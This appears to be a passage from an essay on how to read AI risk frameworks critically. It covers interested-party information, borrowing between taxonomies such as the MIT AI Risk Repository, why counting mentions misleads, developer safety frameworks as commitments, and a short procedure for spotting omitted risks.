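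Economists have studied when a decision maker can rely on information from people who each want to influence the decision. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found that competition between them is not generally enough if the decision maker is poorly informed or unsophisticated, but can help if their interests are sufficiently opposed. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the result, all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, somebody wants it known.

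Job losses come close to meeting this condition. Trade unions have reason to publish evidence that AI is destroying jobs, and developers have reason to publish evidence against it. AI welfare is a harder case, because few organisations gain anything by raising it. The economic model also depends on the parties providing information that others can verify, and forecasts about future AI systems often can't be verified.

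### Borrowing and the counting of mentions

Frameworks can also share a blind spot because their authors borrow from one another. Slattery and colleagues based the MIT AI Risk Repository's classification of harms on the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, partly because it and related papers were among the most cited in their review. Six of the repository's seven broad domains closely match Weidinger's six groups. Other organisations have in turn used the repository's work in a set of controls, a governance toolkit and an incident tracker, according to its website. A company that consulted all of these might think it had several independent sources, when much of their structure came from one group of researchers, most of whom worked at DeepMind.

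Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, warned against siding with whichever view has the most supporters, arguing that opinions add nothing if they are not independent. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting supporters is often a bad idea but denies that dependent opinions always add nothing.

For the repository, Slattery and colleagues tested Weidinger's categories by trying to sort risks from other documents into them. Many risks didn't fit, especially failures of AI safety, security vulnerabilities and the effects of competition between developers, so the team revised the scheme. Their partial agreement with Weidinger is therefore some evidence that the categories are useful, and much stronger evidence than if they had copied the scheme without testing it.

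Counting how many frameworks mention a risk is misleading because of borrowing and repetition. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that the repository lists equivalent concepts from different frameworks as separate entries. The repository also includes several similar taxonomies from Weidinger's group, and each adds to the count.

Suppose a collection has ten frameworks, four by one team and one each by six other teams. All four of the first team's frameworks mention risk X, which no other team mentions. Two of the other teams mention risk Y. X then appears in 40% of the frameworks and Y in 20%, but two of the seven teams (29%) mention Y and only one (14%) mentions X. Counting by team is usually better, but it still counts the same view twice if one team has copied from another.

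Splitting a risk into parts can also make it seem more important to readers. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people thought a cause of car trouble was more important when a fault tree showed it as two branches instead of one. A reader who sees the 60 separate entries on discrimination in *AIR 2024* could easily make the same mistake.

### A framework as a statement of what its author will do

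Authorship matters most when the reader wants to know what an organisation will do, because only the organisation can commit itself. A university's taxonomy may describe cyberattacks better than a developer's policy does, but a customer can't use it to find out whether the developer will withhold a dangerous model.

Bias in the choice of risks is also less of a problem here. If a developer sets thresholds only for the dangers it cares about, the document still describes its plans accurately. Omissions are much easier to interpret than in the other two uses. If a danger has no threshold, the policy contains no commitment to act on it, although another of the company's documents may.

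The main question is whether the author will keep the commitment, and vague wording makes this hard to judge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that other researchers have found unclear thresholds and weak risk governance, and have questioned whether developers' tests measure what they should. Several groups, including the Future of Life Institute, have published scores for the frameworks, but a high score wouldn't prove that a company follows its framework. To judge that, the reader needs evidence of what the company did when a model approached a threshold, preferably from someone outside the company.

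The date also matters more in this use than in the others. A good 2023 description of fraud may still be useful, but a 2023 commitment is worthless if the company has since withdrawn it.

### How to read a framework

People who can't judge a technical claim directly can still ask useful questions about the experts who make it. Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends asking whether the arguments make sense, which experts seem more credible, how many experts are on each side, whether they have relevant interests or biases, and what their track records are. For a risk framework, a shorter procedure that includes omissions would be:

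1. Identify the genre, author, funder and date.
2. List the risks that are absent.
3. Compare the framework with one from a differently placed author, ideally someone with a reason to publicise what the first author might leave out.

The research on fault trees suggests that the second step is harder than it looks. One solution is for readers to list the risks they expect before opening the document. Another is to use someone else's list.

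An important risk may also be one that the reader has never heard of. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls a belief "coverage-supported" if it rests on the thought that "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". *Social Epistemic Warrant?* (Levy, 2026) explains that this reasoning works only if reliable informants would have discovered the fact and the news would have reached the person concerned. It therefore suits broad claims that matter to public policy better than obscure details. In Goldberg's *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, a friend confidently denies that extreme poverty has fallen worldwide, because he thinks he would have heard about it. It had fallen considerably, with little news coverage. Most frameworks omit multi-agent risks, so a reader who has never heard of them could make a similar mistake.

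The repository is a good document to try the procedure on because Slattery and colleagues declare their funding and interests. It is a research taxonomy and a synthesis, and the March 2026 version includes documents found up to December 2025. Most of its ten authors work at MIT or the University of Queensland. One is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, and two work for Harmony Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI risks and could benefit from more demand for evaluations. Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI safety research, funded the repository.

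These interests might lead a reader to expect too much emphasis on AI safety, and the domain that the team added to Weidinger's six concerns AI safety and system failures. The team published its data and its reason for adding the domain, so readers can check the coding. The paper also states that the funder had no role in the research and that the two employees' interests did not affect the results. The coding is better evidence than those statements because readers can't verify them.

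A reader could look for gaps in the repository by comparing its 24 categories with the 45 in *AIR 2024*. For example, the repository has no separate category for disrupting social order. Among the governments in that study, only China's covered this risk, so the reader would have to decide how much of it is harm to the public and how much is only a threat to the government.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* can supply the missing severity ratings. But researchers from the same two universities led that study and used a very similar list, so the reader would need another source for an independent check on what the list leaves out.
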